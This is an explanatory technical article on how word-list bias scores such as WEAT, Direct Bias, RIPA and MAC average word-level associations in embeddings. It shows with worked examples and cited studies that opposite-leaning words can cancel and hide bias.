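# Word-list measures of bias and words that point in opposite directions

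## How does a list of words become a bias score?

Word-list bias tests measure social bias in language technology, such as a tendency to connect science with men or nursing with women. A researcher picks a list of words that share a theme, computes how much closer each word lies to one social group than to another, and averages the results into a single number. The best-known tests date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers still use them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists one of them, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), among its measures of model bias. A recruitment study, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), applied WEAT to job postings with two current embedding models.

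A bias score averages over the words on a list. Those words can lean in opposite directions, and the average may not show it.

### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Two sets of vectors recur in this literature. One comes from the algorithm word2vec, trained on Google News articles, and has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. The other comes from the algorithm GloVe, trained on 840 billion words of web text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used the GloVe set to build WEAT.

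The GloVe vocabulary is case-sensitive, so "Science" and "science" have separate vectors. But a spelling with several meanings has only one vector, whose 300 numbers reflect all of its uses. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, give the example of "man", which can be a male person, an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station").

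The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the cosine is 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so (6, 8) has the same cosine with any other vector as (3, 4) does.

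### Scoring one word

A bias test needs two kinds of words. Target words are the ones whose bias the researcher wants to measure, such as "engineer". Attribute words stand for the groups or qualities of comparison, such as "she" and "he", or "pleasant" and "unpleasant". With two sets of attribute words, A and B, the word-level score of a target word *w* is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

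$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose A contains "he" and "man", and B contains "she" and "woman". Suppose also that "engineer" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the words in B. (The figures are invented. They come from a worked example by Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, who attached them to other words.) Then:

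$$s=\frac{0.6+0.7}{2}-\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}=0.65-0.15=0.5$$

The score's sign gives the word's direction. Here it is positive, so "engineer" leans male. The magnitude is the score without its sign, 0.5. The sign depends on which set comes first, so swapping A and B changes the score to −0.5. Papers differ on the order, so a plus sign means "male" in some and "female" in others.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that this score is zero for a single word exactly when the word is equally similar to both attribute sets. They also proved that the largest value the score can reach depends on how far apart the two sets lie in the particular embedding, so a score of 0.5 in two different models need not mean equally strong bias.

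Many studies shrink each attribute set to one word, which leaves a gender pair such as (she, he). Two other word-level rules start from such a pair. The relational inner product association, or RIPA, takes the difference between the pair's two vectors, scales that difference to length 1, and multiplies it with the target word's vector:

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

Its sign gives the direction, as before. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed RIPA as a replacement for the cosine score after finding theoretical flaws in it. One flaw arises because the cosine score divides by the length of each attribute word's vector, which in embeddings like word2vec and GloVe tracks how often the word occurs. They proved that, as a result, a word with no gender association in the underlying text can still get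 a non-zero score if one attribute word is more common than the other. They add that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because "man" and "woman" are about equally common, which may not be true of "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words.

The neighbourhood measure takes the 100 words nearest to the target word, counts how many lean female and how many lean male, and divides the difference by 100. It comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which studied embeddings from which other researchers had removed the gender direction. In such an embedding, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

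These rules can give the same word different scores. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) compared the cosine rule, RIPA and the neighbourhood measure and found low consistency among them for most target words. The scores were correlated (0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood measure, 0.92 between RIPA and the cosine rule), so the rules often rank words similarly even though they disagree on the values.

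### WEAT: the difference between two lists

WEAT takes two themed lists of target words, X and Y, and two attribute sets. Its summary number is the effect size:

$$d=\frac{\text{signed mean of }X-\text{signed mean of }Y}{\text{standard deviation of all the scores}}$$

A list's signed mean is the average of its word-level scores, with their plus and minus signs kept. The standard deviation covers the words of both lists together and measures how widely their scores spread.

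Let X be "engineer" and "physicist", with scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and let Y be "nurse" and "librarian", with scores of −0.6 and −0.3. The signed means are 0.4 and −0.45, so the gap is 0.85. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.444, and the effect size is 0.85 / 0.444 = 1.92. (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print 1.93 for the same scores.)

Two versions of the standard deviation are in common use, and the choice matters for short lists. The population version divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words, and the sample version divides it by that number minus one. The sample version would give 1.66 here. All worked examples from here on use the population version, as Schröder and colleagues do.

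With the population version, the effect size can never exceed 2. The reason is that, when the lists are equally long, the variance of all the scores (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the average variance inside the lists, V, and the square of half the gap, G.

$$d=\frac{G}{\sqrt{V+G^2/4}}$$

If all the words within each list have the same score, V is zero and *d* is exactly 2, however small the gap between the lists. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) state the same maximum in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the WEAT paper. A list of one word has no internal spread. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on the attribute words "womanly" and "manly", the two scores differed by 0.001 and the effect size was 2.0. A large effect size therefore means that the lists are well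 separated relative to their spread, which can happen even when no word leans strongly.

Each list's mean keeps the signs of its words' scores, so a word at −0.3 counts as −0.3 and words with opposite signs offset each other. But the difference between the two means doesn't depend on where zero is. Halving all four scores in the example and adding 0.35 to each gives "engineer" and "physicist" 0.60 and 0.50, and "nurse" and "librarian" 0.05 and 0.20. Every word now leans male, but the effect size is still 1.92. The sign of *d* therefore gives only the direction of one list relative to the other.

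*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* compared 20 "agentic" job postings (the vocabulary of drive and leadership) with 20 "communal" ones (cooperation and care), and obtained effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. It concludes that the communal postings lie closer to the female attributes than to the male ones "by construction". That does not follow, because both sets of postings could lie closer to the male attributes and still produce these effect sizes. A reader would have to check the study's plot of each posting's score to find out.

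WEAT also comes with a significance test. The test statistic is the gap again, this time with sums in place of means (*s*(*w*) is short for the word-level score):

$$S(X,Y)=\sum_{w\in X}s(w)-\sum_{w\in Y}s(w)$$

The permutation test pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is greater than the one for the real lists. (Caliskan and colleagues describe the test in prose as permuting the attribute words, but their formula re-splits the target words.) The four-word example has six possible splits. The real one gives 1.7, and the others give 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.7. No split gives more than 1.7, so the p-value is 0 by the formula, or one in six if the real split is counted. Two lists of eight words have 12,870 possible splits, so much smaller p-values are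 possible. A small p-value reflects the separation between the lists and does not show whether the words within a list agree.

### Direct Bias: the average magnitude

Bolukbasi and colleagues took a more geometric route. They collected ten gender pairs, among them (she, he), (woman, man), (daughter, son) and (Mary, John), and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. If gender worked the same way in every pair, the ten differences would be parallel. They are not, so the researchers extracted the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the differences. This is the gender direction, *g*. For a list N of words that ought to be neutral, Direct Bias is:

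$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^{c}$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 0, a word with any gender component, however small, counts as 1. The usual choice is *c* = 1, which makes the formula the mean of the absolute cosines.

The vertical bars remove each cosine's sign before averaging. This keeps opposing words from cancelling, which is an advantage over WEAT, but the score doesn't show the direction of the bias. Four words with cosines of 0.08 towards "she" get a Direct Bias of 0.08, and so does a set with two words at 0.08 towards "she" and two at 0.08 towards "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues also reported a Direct Bias of 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, and they took it to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component.

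Whether 0.08 is large depends on the embedding. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different sizes on the same Wikipedia text and found that Direct Bias shrinks towards zero as the vectors gain dimensions, meaning more numbers per word. They attribute this to cosine similarity itself, since the cosines between randomly chosen words also shrank in their data. The number of dimensions often mattered more than the choice of text.

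In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) use "Direct Bias" for a signed score of a single word, computed from one gender pair. With vectors of length 1, this score equals the word-level score *s* defined above. Below, "Direct Bias" always means the unsigned average over a list.

### MAC: an average distance

Both measures so far contrast two groups. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, wanted one that could handle race and religion, with three or more groups at once. Their measure is MAC. They named it "mean average cosine similarity", but it in fact averages cosine *distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine. With a list T of target words and several attribute sets A₁ to Aₙ:

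$$\text{MAC}=\frac{1}{|T|\,n}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(t,a)\bigr)$$

For religion, T contains words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and the attribute sets include stereotypes such as "violent" and "greedy". Manzini and colleagues interpret values closer to 1 as less bias, because unrelated words should have cosines near 0.

MAC keeps the sign of each cosine (a negative cosine gives a distance above 1), but it doesn't show which group a word leans toward. *The SAME score* (2022) points out that this is because MAC uses the associations directly and never contrasts one group with another. In the earlier "engineer" example, the distances from "he" and "man" average 0.35, those from "she" and "woman" average 0.85, and MAC is 0.60. Exchanging the male and female cosines makes "engineer" lean just as strongly female, but MAC is still 0.60.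 Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make a related complaint about the religion test, which averages the distances between every religious word and every stereotype, whether or not the stereotype is about that religion. They also note that Manzini and colleagues had no control list of neutral words, which makes it hard to say how far below 1 an ordinary, unbiased list would fall.

### Where the lists came from

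Most of the standard word lists are older than the bias tests that use them. They come from psychology, particularly the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words. If people are quicker when "flower" words share a response with pleasant words than when "insect" words do, psychologists infer that flowers and pleasantness are linked in the mind. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and reused the word lists from the published experiments. They state in their 2016 draft that they never invented a list of their own. They used lists because many words have several meanings, which makes comparisons of single words noisy, and a small set of words was supposed to control for that.

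The aim was to show that ordinary text carries the same associations that psychologists had found in people. In GloVe all ten tests came out statistically significant. In word2vec nine did, and the exception was the test on young and old people's names. The table gives seven of the ten:

| Target lists | Attribute sets | Effect size, GloVe | Effect size, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
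| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts | Male / female terms | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing these numbers with effect sizes from human experiments, because the "subjects" here are words, not people. The lists are also short, with eight words a side in each gender test in the table. In the career test, the names are the targets and words like "salary" and "wedding" are the attributes. Later researchers, including Du and colleagues, reversed these roles and scored the career and family words themselves.

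The occupation list and the ten gender pairs come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who wanted to show that embeddings contain gender stereotypes and then remove them. Their title refers to an analogy from the Google News embedding. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies on the pattern of "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers about each. For 29 of the analogies, at least five of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype.

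Some of the early evidence came from scoring words individually rather than averaging over a list, which preserved the direction of each word's bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the gender lean of each occupation word with crowd ratings of how stereotyped the occupation was, and found a correlation of 0.51. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's score and the percentage of its workers who were women.

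The two groups also treated capitalized words differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed every word with an upper-case letter before their main analysis. The science list that Caliskan and colleagues took from psychology includes "Einstein" and "NASA" alongside "physics" and "experiment", and one of their two arts lists includes "Shakespeare".

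## What does an average hide when words on one list point in opposite directions?

A signed mean of zero can come from four neutral words, or from two words that lean male and two that lean just as far female. The table gives three invented lists of four words each, with a plus sign for male and a minus sign for female.

| List | Word-level scores | Signed mean | Mean magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
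| L1 | +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| L2 | +0.04, +0.04, −0.04, −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| L3 | +0.10, +0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

L1 and L2 have the same mean magnitude, so you can't tell from it that only L1 leans one way. The signed mean distinguishes these two lists, but it is zero for both L2 and L3, even though every word on L3 leans 2.5 times as strongly as any word on L2.

### Splitting the total into agreement and disagreement

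A short piece of algebra shows where the information goes. Call the signed mean *m*, and write each word's score as *m* plus a deviation, *e*. The square of the score is then *m*² + 2*me* + *e*². Now average over the *n* words on the list. The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of *e*² is the variance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^2=m^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-m)^2$$

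The mean square measures how much gender association the words carry, regardless of direction. It equals the squared signed mean, *m*², plus the variance. The *m*² term is the part the words share, and the variance is the part on which they differ. L1 and L2 both have a mean square of 0.0016, but it is all *m*² for L1 and all variance for L2. L3 has a mean square of 0.01, which is also all variance.

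If one word's score changes from *s* to −*s*, the signed mean moves by 2*s*/*n*, while the mean magnitude and the mean square stay the same. The mean square equals *m*² plus the variance, so the variance rises by as much as *m*² falls. Reversing one word on L1 halves the signed mean to 0.02, so *m*² drops from 0.0016 to 0.0004 and the variance rises from 0 to 0.0012. Reversing a second word gives L2.

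A reversal is harder to notice on a longer list. If eight words each score +0.04, reversing the sign of one score lowers the signed mean from 0.04 to 0.03. A reader would probably take that for a slightly weaker bias and have no reason to suspect that one word points in the opposite direction.

Variance alone doesn't reveal opposing words either, because it also rises when words lean the same way with different strengths. The scores +0.02, +0.02, +0.10 and +0.10 have the same variance as L2, and all four lean male. A better indicator is the gap between the mean magnitude and the size of the signed mean. A word with the same sign as the signed mean raises both equally, while an opposing word raises the mean magnitude and lowers the size of the signed mean by the same amount. So the gap is twice the total magnitude of the opposing words, divided by *n*, and it is zero only when no word opposes.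 For L1 with one word reversed, it is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, which is 2 × 0.04 / 4.

The same choice between a signed and an unsigned average arises with large language models. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable a model makes a phrase such as "are good at math" after one group's name than after another's, then subtracted the same difference for an opposite phrase. They advise against using this signed score for totals, because opposite effects for the same group cancel across attributes. For totals they propose an unsigned score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the attribute. This score grows roughly with the square of the signed one, so averaging it is much like taking the mean square above. Effects no longer cancel, but their direction is lost, so they keep the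 signed score for looking at individual stereotypes.

### Three conclusions that fail

A positive signed mean for a list of science words is weak evidence that science leans male. If one word scores +0.46 and seven score −0.02, the signed mean is +0.04, the same as for L1, even though seven of the eight words lean female. A signed mean near zero is no better as evidence that science is neutral, since L3 has one too.

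**Model B is less biased than model A.** Suppose the same four words get L1's scores in model A and L3's in model B. By the signed mean, A has a bias of 0.04 and B has none. By the mean magnitude, B is 2.5 times as biased as A. If the worry is that software will treat particular words as male or female, B is worse for every word on the list. (All this assumes that a score of 0.04 means the same in both models. As the previous section explained, it need not.)

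Some bias scores for language models have this weakness by design. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) tests models after compression, which stores their numbers at lower precision. In one of its tests, each question has two stereotyped options and two counter-stereotyped ones. A response counts as stereotyped if the model gives the stereotyped pair at least half of the probability. The bias score is lowest when stereotyped and counter-stereotyped responses are equally frequent. Because the score ignores how far each response is from 50% and lets opposite directions offset each other, a model that puts 99% on the stereotyped pair in half of the questions and 1% in the rest gets the same score as a model that puts 51% on it in half and 49% in the rest.

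Researchers who try to remove bias from a model usually run an association test before and after. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) uses the effect size as the amount of bias and treats a smaller absolute value as less bias detected. Suppose that before treatment every word in list X scores +0.04 and every word in list Y scores −0.04, which gives the maximum effect size of 2. After treatment, half the words in each list score +0.04 and half score −0.04, as in L2. The effect size is now 0, so the debiasing appears to have worked, but it has only reversed the signs of half the scores without changing any word's magnitude.

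That example is contrived, since no sensible method sets out to flip words. A more plausible method would remove whatever lean the words share. Suppose the scores are +0.01, +0.03, +0.05 and +0.07, with a signed mean of 0.04, and the method subtracts 0.04 from each. The new scores are −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, so two words that leaned male now lean female. The signed mean falls to zero, but the mean magnitude only halves, from 0.04 to 0.02. In the decomposition, the mean square falls from 0.0021 to 0.0005, because the subtraction removes all of *m*² and none of the variance. The method did reduce the bias, but the signed mean makes it look as if no bias is left.

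### A condition that the effect size violates

Schröder and colleagues turned this complaint into a formal requirement. They take words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse" (but not "aunt", which is female by definition), and call a word biased if it is more similar to one group's attribute set than to another's. Under their definition of aggregated bias, a set of such words is biased if at least one word in it is biased. This holds even if the biases cancel on average or most of the words are unbiased, because, they argue, individual biases can still do harm. All three lists in the table are biased by this definition.

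They call a bias score "unbiased-trustworthy" if it takes its no-bias value when, and only when, every word in the set is equally similar to all the groups.

A WEAT effect size of 0 means no bias, so Schröder and colleagues need only one set of biased words with an effect size of 0 to show that the measure violates the condition. Suppose list X contains words *t*₁ and *t*₂, and list Y contains *t*₃ and *t*₄. Words *t*₁ and *t*₃ have the same score, *p*, while *t*₂ and *t*₄ have a different score, *q*. Both lists then have a signed mean of (*p* + *q*)/2, so the gap between them is 0. The effect size is this gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which is positive because *p* and *q* differ, so the effect size is also 0.

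It remains to show that two different words can share a non-zero score. With one attribute word on each side and all vectors scaled to length 1, the score of a word *t* is the product *t* · (*a* − *b*). So *t*₁ and *t*₃ have equal scores whenever

$$(a-b)\cdot(t_1-t_3)=0,$$

that is, whenever the difference between the two words is at right angles to the difference between the attribute words. Vectors with 300 numbers leave plenty of room for that, and *p* can be well away from zero.

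If *p* is +0.10 and *q* is −0.10, each list contains one male and one female word, and the two cancel as in L3. The effect size is also 0 if *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.04, although all four words then lean male. The theorem therefore applies even when no words point in opposite directions. An effect size of zero may mean that words cancel inside each list, or that the two lists lean the same way to the same degree.

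The effect size also fails the other half of the condition, which requires it to be 0 when every word is perfectly neutral. In that case all the scores are 0, so their standard deviation is 0 too, and the effect size is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

The word-level score *s*, by contrast, meets the condition. WEAT's trouble starts when it combines the words.

Direct Bias removes the signs before it averages, but Schröder and colleagues proved that it also violates the condition, for a different reason. Its scores depend on the gender direction, which is the direction in which the gender pairs vary most, and this can differ from the direction that separates the genders. Their proof uses two gender pairs in two dimensions. With simple numbers filled in, the female words are (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners are (1, −2) and (1, 2). The female words are on the left and the male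 words are on the right, but the vectors vary more vertically than horizontally, so the first principal component, which serves as the gender direction, is the vertical axis. A word at (0, 1) is equally similar to both genders but gets the highest possible Direct Bias, 1, while a word at (1, 0) is as male as it can be but gets 0.

Schröder and colleagues examined 25 gender pairs in the language model BERT and found that the pairs' directions correlated only weakly with one another. The first principal component mostly followed two of the pairs, and it represented the other 23 better when those two were left out. Removing the signs prevents scores from cancelling in an average, but the magnitudes are still unreliable if the direction used to measure them represents the pairs poorly.

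Taken literally, the definition of aggregated bias makes practically every list in every embedding biased, because cosines are continuous and a real word will almost never be exactly as close to "he" as to "she". The definition works well for testing formulas, since a formula that gives zero for L3 has clearly missed the bias in that list. To judge an actual list, a researcher also needs a threshold below which a lean is too small to matter.

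### Was WEAT ever meant to show that bias is absent?

A defender of WEAT can reply that these arguments fault the test for not doing something it was never designed to do. Caliskan and colleagues designed it to test one stated stereotype. Their null hypothesis is that the two lists do not differ in their relative similarity to the two attribute sets, and they describe the effect size as a normalized measure of how separated the two distributions of scores are. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true, let alone that every word is neutral.

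Schröder and colleagues accept this, writing that WEAT is suited to confirming that a stereotype exists in a model but cannot prove that none does. May, Wang and colleagues had already written in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) that WEAT and the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), their extension of it to whole sentences, can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. They also cautioned strongly against treating the average significant effect size as an absolute measure of bias.

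The objection is correct, so the theorem does not undermine the original results. Caliskan and colleagues reported large, significant differences between lists. An effect size of zero can conceal bias, but that is no reason to doubt an effect size of 1.24.

However, this defence does not support later claims that debiasing worked, because those claims infer less bias from a smaller score, an inference the defence gives up. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) makes this criticism of Sent-Debias, an earlier method. The evidence for that method came mainly from SEAT results that were not statistically significant, so it could not conclusively show that bias had gone down.

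Even a large effect size cannot establish that "science is male and the arts are female", because it compares the two lists only with each other.

Another defence of averaging is that it cancels noise. A word with several meanings may lean one way for reasons unrelated to the theme. If the deviations in L2 are noise of this kind, L2 is a neutral theme measured four times, with an error of 0.04 each time. But L2 could also consist of two words with a real male lean and two with a real female lean, in which case the average hides these leans. The signed mean is 0 in both cases. Scoring the same words with another gender pair or in another embedding would help to tell the two cases apart, since a real lean should persist and noise should not. Until someone has checked, the average is an estimate of the theme's lean only if we assume that the theme has one.

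### A high effect size

An effect size can be high even when some words on a list point the opposite way from the rest. Suppose lists X and Y have eight words each, as in the standard gender tests, and every word scores either +1 or −1. All the words in Y score −1. The words in X should score +1, but any wholly opposing word scores −1. With one such word, X has a signed mean of 0.75 and the gap between the lists is 1.75. Of the 16 scores, seven are +1 and nine are −1, so their standard deviation is 0.992. The effect size is 1.75 / 0.992 = 1.76.

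| Opposing words in X (of 8) | Signed mean of X | Effect size, population version | Effect size, sample version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

If two of the eight words in X point fully the opposite way, the effect size is still 1.55 out of a possible 2. With four, X is evenly split and has no overall lean, yet the effect size is 1.15. Caliskan and colleagues note that studies of people conventionally count 0.8 as large, though that scale does not carry over directly to words. A word that opposes only slightly barely lowers the effect size. With seven words in X at +1 and one at −0.1, it is 1.93.

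The last column matters for comparison with published results. According to the supplementary materials for May and colleagues' paper, Caliskan and colleagues computed the effect size with the sample standard deviation, so the ceiling for their eight-word tests was 1.94, not 2.

Their results for science against arts (1.24) and maths against arts (1.06) are close to the bottom rows of the table. They do not show that three or four of the science words lean female, because an effect size also falls when words agree in direction but differ in strength. Suppose X has scores of +0.40, +0.02, +0.02 and +0.02, and all four words in Y score −0.02. Every word leans the expected way, and the effect size is 1.00. Now suppose X has scores of +0.10, +0.10, +0.10 and −0.10, and all four words in Y score −0.10. One word in X is wholly opposing, but the effect size is 1.55. The first effect size is lower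 because one word in X leans much more strongly than the rest.

The effect size can reach its maximum even when words lean opposite to the hypothesized direction. If every word in X scores +0.05 and every word in Y scores +0.04, the effect size is 2, yet every word in Y leans male even though the hypothesis is that Y is the female list.

### A low effect size

A value near zero is informative in one respect: it implies that the lists overlap, meaning that at least one word in X scores no higher than some word in Y. If two lists of *m* words do not overlap, the effect size cannot be smaller than

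$$d_{\min}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{2m-1}}$$

To derive this, suppose every word in X scores higher than every word in Y. Adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the effect size unchanged, so shift them until zero lies between the two lists. The X scores are now positive and the Y scores negative. Let *P* be the total magnitude of the X scores and *Q* that of the Y scores. The gap between the means is (*P* + *Q*)/*m*. The squares of the X scores add up to at most *P*², and those of the Y scores to at most *Q*², which limits the variance:

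$$\text{variance}\le\frac{P^2+Q^2}{2m}-\left(\frac{P-Q}{2m}\right)^2$$

Dividing the squared gap by this limit gives

$$d^2\ge\frac{4(P+Q)^2}{2m(P^2+Q^2)-(P-Q)^2}\ge\frac{4}{2m-1}$$

The last step holds because (2*m* − 1)(*P* + *Q*)² exceeds the denominator by 4*PQ*(*m* − 1), which is never negative. The effect size comes close to this minimum when one word is far from all the others and the rest are close together, each barely on its own side.

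With one word per list, the minimum and maximum effect sizes are both 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues had proved this case separately. They found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". The effect size was 2.0 both times.

The minimum is 0.52 for eight words per list and 0.29 for 25. (With the sample version of the standard deviation, the formula is √(2/*m*), which gives 0.50 and 0.28.) The same limits apply to negative effect sizes, with the lists in the opposite order. The test on young and old people's names, with eight names per list, gave −0.08 in word2vec. This is closer to zero than the limit for eight words, so some young names must have been less pleasant than some old ones, and some must have been more pleasant.

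An effect size of 0 shows only that the two lists' scores overlap. It is 0 for two copies of L2 and also for two copies of L3, because multiplying every score by 2.5 multiplies both the gap and the standard deviation by 2.5. It is also 0 for two lists that lean male by the same amount, and it can be close to 0 for two lists of nearly neutral words whose scores differ only by small random amounts. People usually mean this last case when they call a result unbiased.

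### Better separation, lower score

The invented examples above suggest that effect sizes can put two cases in the wrong order. Schröder and colleagues found this in an existing language model, DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT. They scored job titles that people stereotype as male or female, using 25 attribute words per gender, and computed the effect size for two selections of titles. The male and female titles formed clearly distinct groups in the smaller selection but were only almost separable in the larger one. Most people would say the smaller selection shows the more obvious bias, but it had the lower effect size.

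A change in the spread within the lists can change the denominator of the effect size, and so raise or lower the effect size, without affecting whether the lists overlap.

A single comparison in one model shows that the order can reverse, but not how often this happens. Schröder and colleagues still see some value in large differences. In OpenAI's early GPT model, the male and female job titles had similar scores, and the effect size was low, as it should be. They recommend using WEAT, always with the p-value, to confirm that a bias exists, but advise against using it to say how large the bias is.

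## Do the words on a themed list agree, and why might they not?

The opposing words so far have been invented examples. The most direct evidence about real lists comes from Du and colleagues, who tested gender bias scores for three kinds of consistency. They found that words on the same list mostly agree, which is the best argument against worrying about averages. But the statistic they used cannot detect whether words differ in direction.

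### Three kinds of consistency

Du and colleagues trained embeddings on two Reddit forums, r/AskScience (about 158 million words) and r/AskHistorians (about 137 million), and on WikiText-103, a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles. For each of the three texts, they ran GloVe 32 times and skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a version of word2vec, 32 times, which produced 192 embeddings in total. Each run had a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, so runs on the same text gave slightly different vectors. They then scored words with 23 gender pairs and the three rules described earlier: the cosine rule, RIPA and the neighbourhood measure.

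Test-retest reliability is the consistency of a word's scores from one seed to another. Du and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the runs agree perfectly and counts as poor below 0.5. Most words and most gender pairs scored above 0.6 under each rule. With SGNS on WikiText-103, only one of 10,000 common English words (0.01%) fell below 0.5. In the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words, the share was 0.1%.

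Consistency between the three scoring rules was low. The training algorithm alone accounted for 43% of the variation in consistency, and the choice of text accounted for less than 3%.

Internal consistency is the one that is relevant to themed lists. Du and colleagues took six eight-word lists from the WEAT experiments: maths, science, career, family and two arts lists. The arts lists share seven of their eight words, so these are not quite six separate tests. For each list, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire belong together. They calculated 18 values per list, one for every combination of text, algorithm and scoring rule.

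Most lists reached an alpha of 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptability. Du and colleagues conclude that most words on a list probably measure gender bias in the same concept. The maths list was the least dependable. Its alphas were high on r/AskScience, but on r/AskHistorians they were low and varied widely with the algorithm and the scoring rule. On WikiText-103, the family list did much better than the maths list.

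### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

For a list of *t* words, the formula is:

$$\alpha=\frac{t}{t-1}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)-\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(s_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Here Var(*sᵢ*) is the variance of word *i*'s scores across the gender pairs, and Var(*T*) is the variance of the list's total score across the same pairs. If the words' scores rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the words' variances, and alpha is close to 1. If the words vary independently, the variance of the total equals that sum, and alpha is 0.

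Variance measures distance from a word's own mean. Adding a constant to all of a word's scores therefore leaves alpha unchanged, even when the constant turns a male lean into a female one. Take two words and three gender pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.07 | 0.0004 |
| Word 2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.0004 |
| Total | −0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.0016 |

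Alpha is 2 × (0.0016 − 0.0008) / 0.0016 = 1, the highest possible value, even though the words' scores have opposite signs on every gender pair. Alpha can also be 0 when all the scores are positive, as with (+0.03, +0.05, +0.07) and (+0.05, +0.08, +0.05).

With the cosine rule and vectors of length 1, a word's score is *w* · *d*, where *d* is the difference between the two vectors of a gender pair. Each pair's difference is the sum of the average difference over all the pairs, *d̄*, and a remainder. A word's mean score is *w* · *d̄*, which gives its direction. Alpha depends only on the remainders, which contain whatever distinguishes (uncle, aunt) from (he, she), such as kinship or formality.

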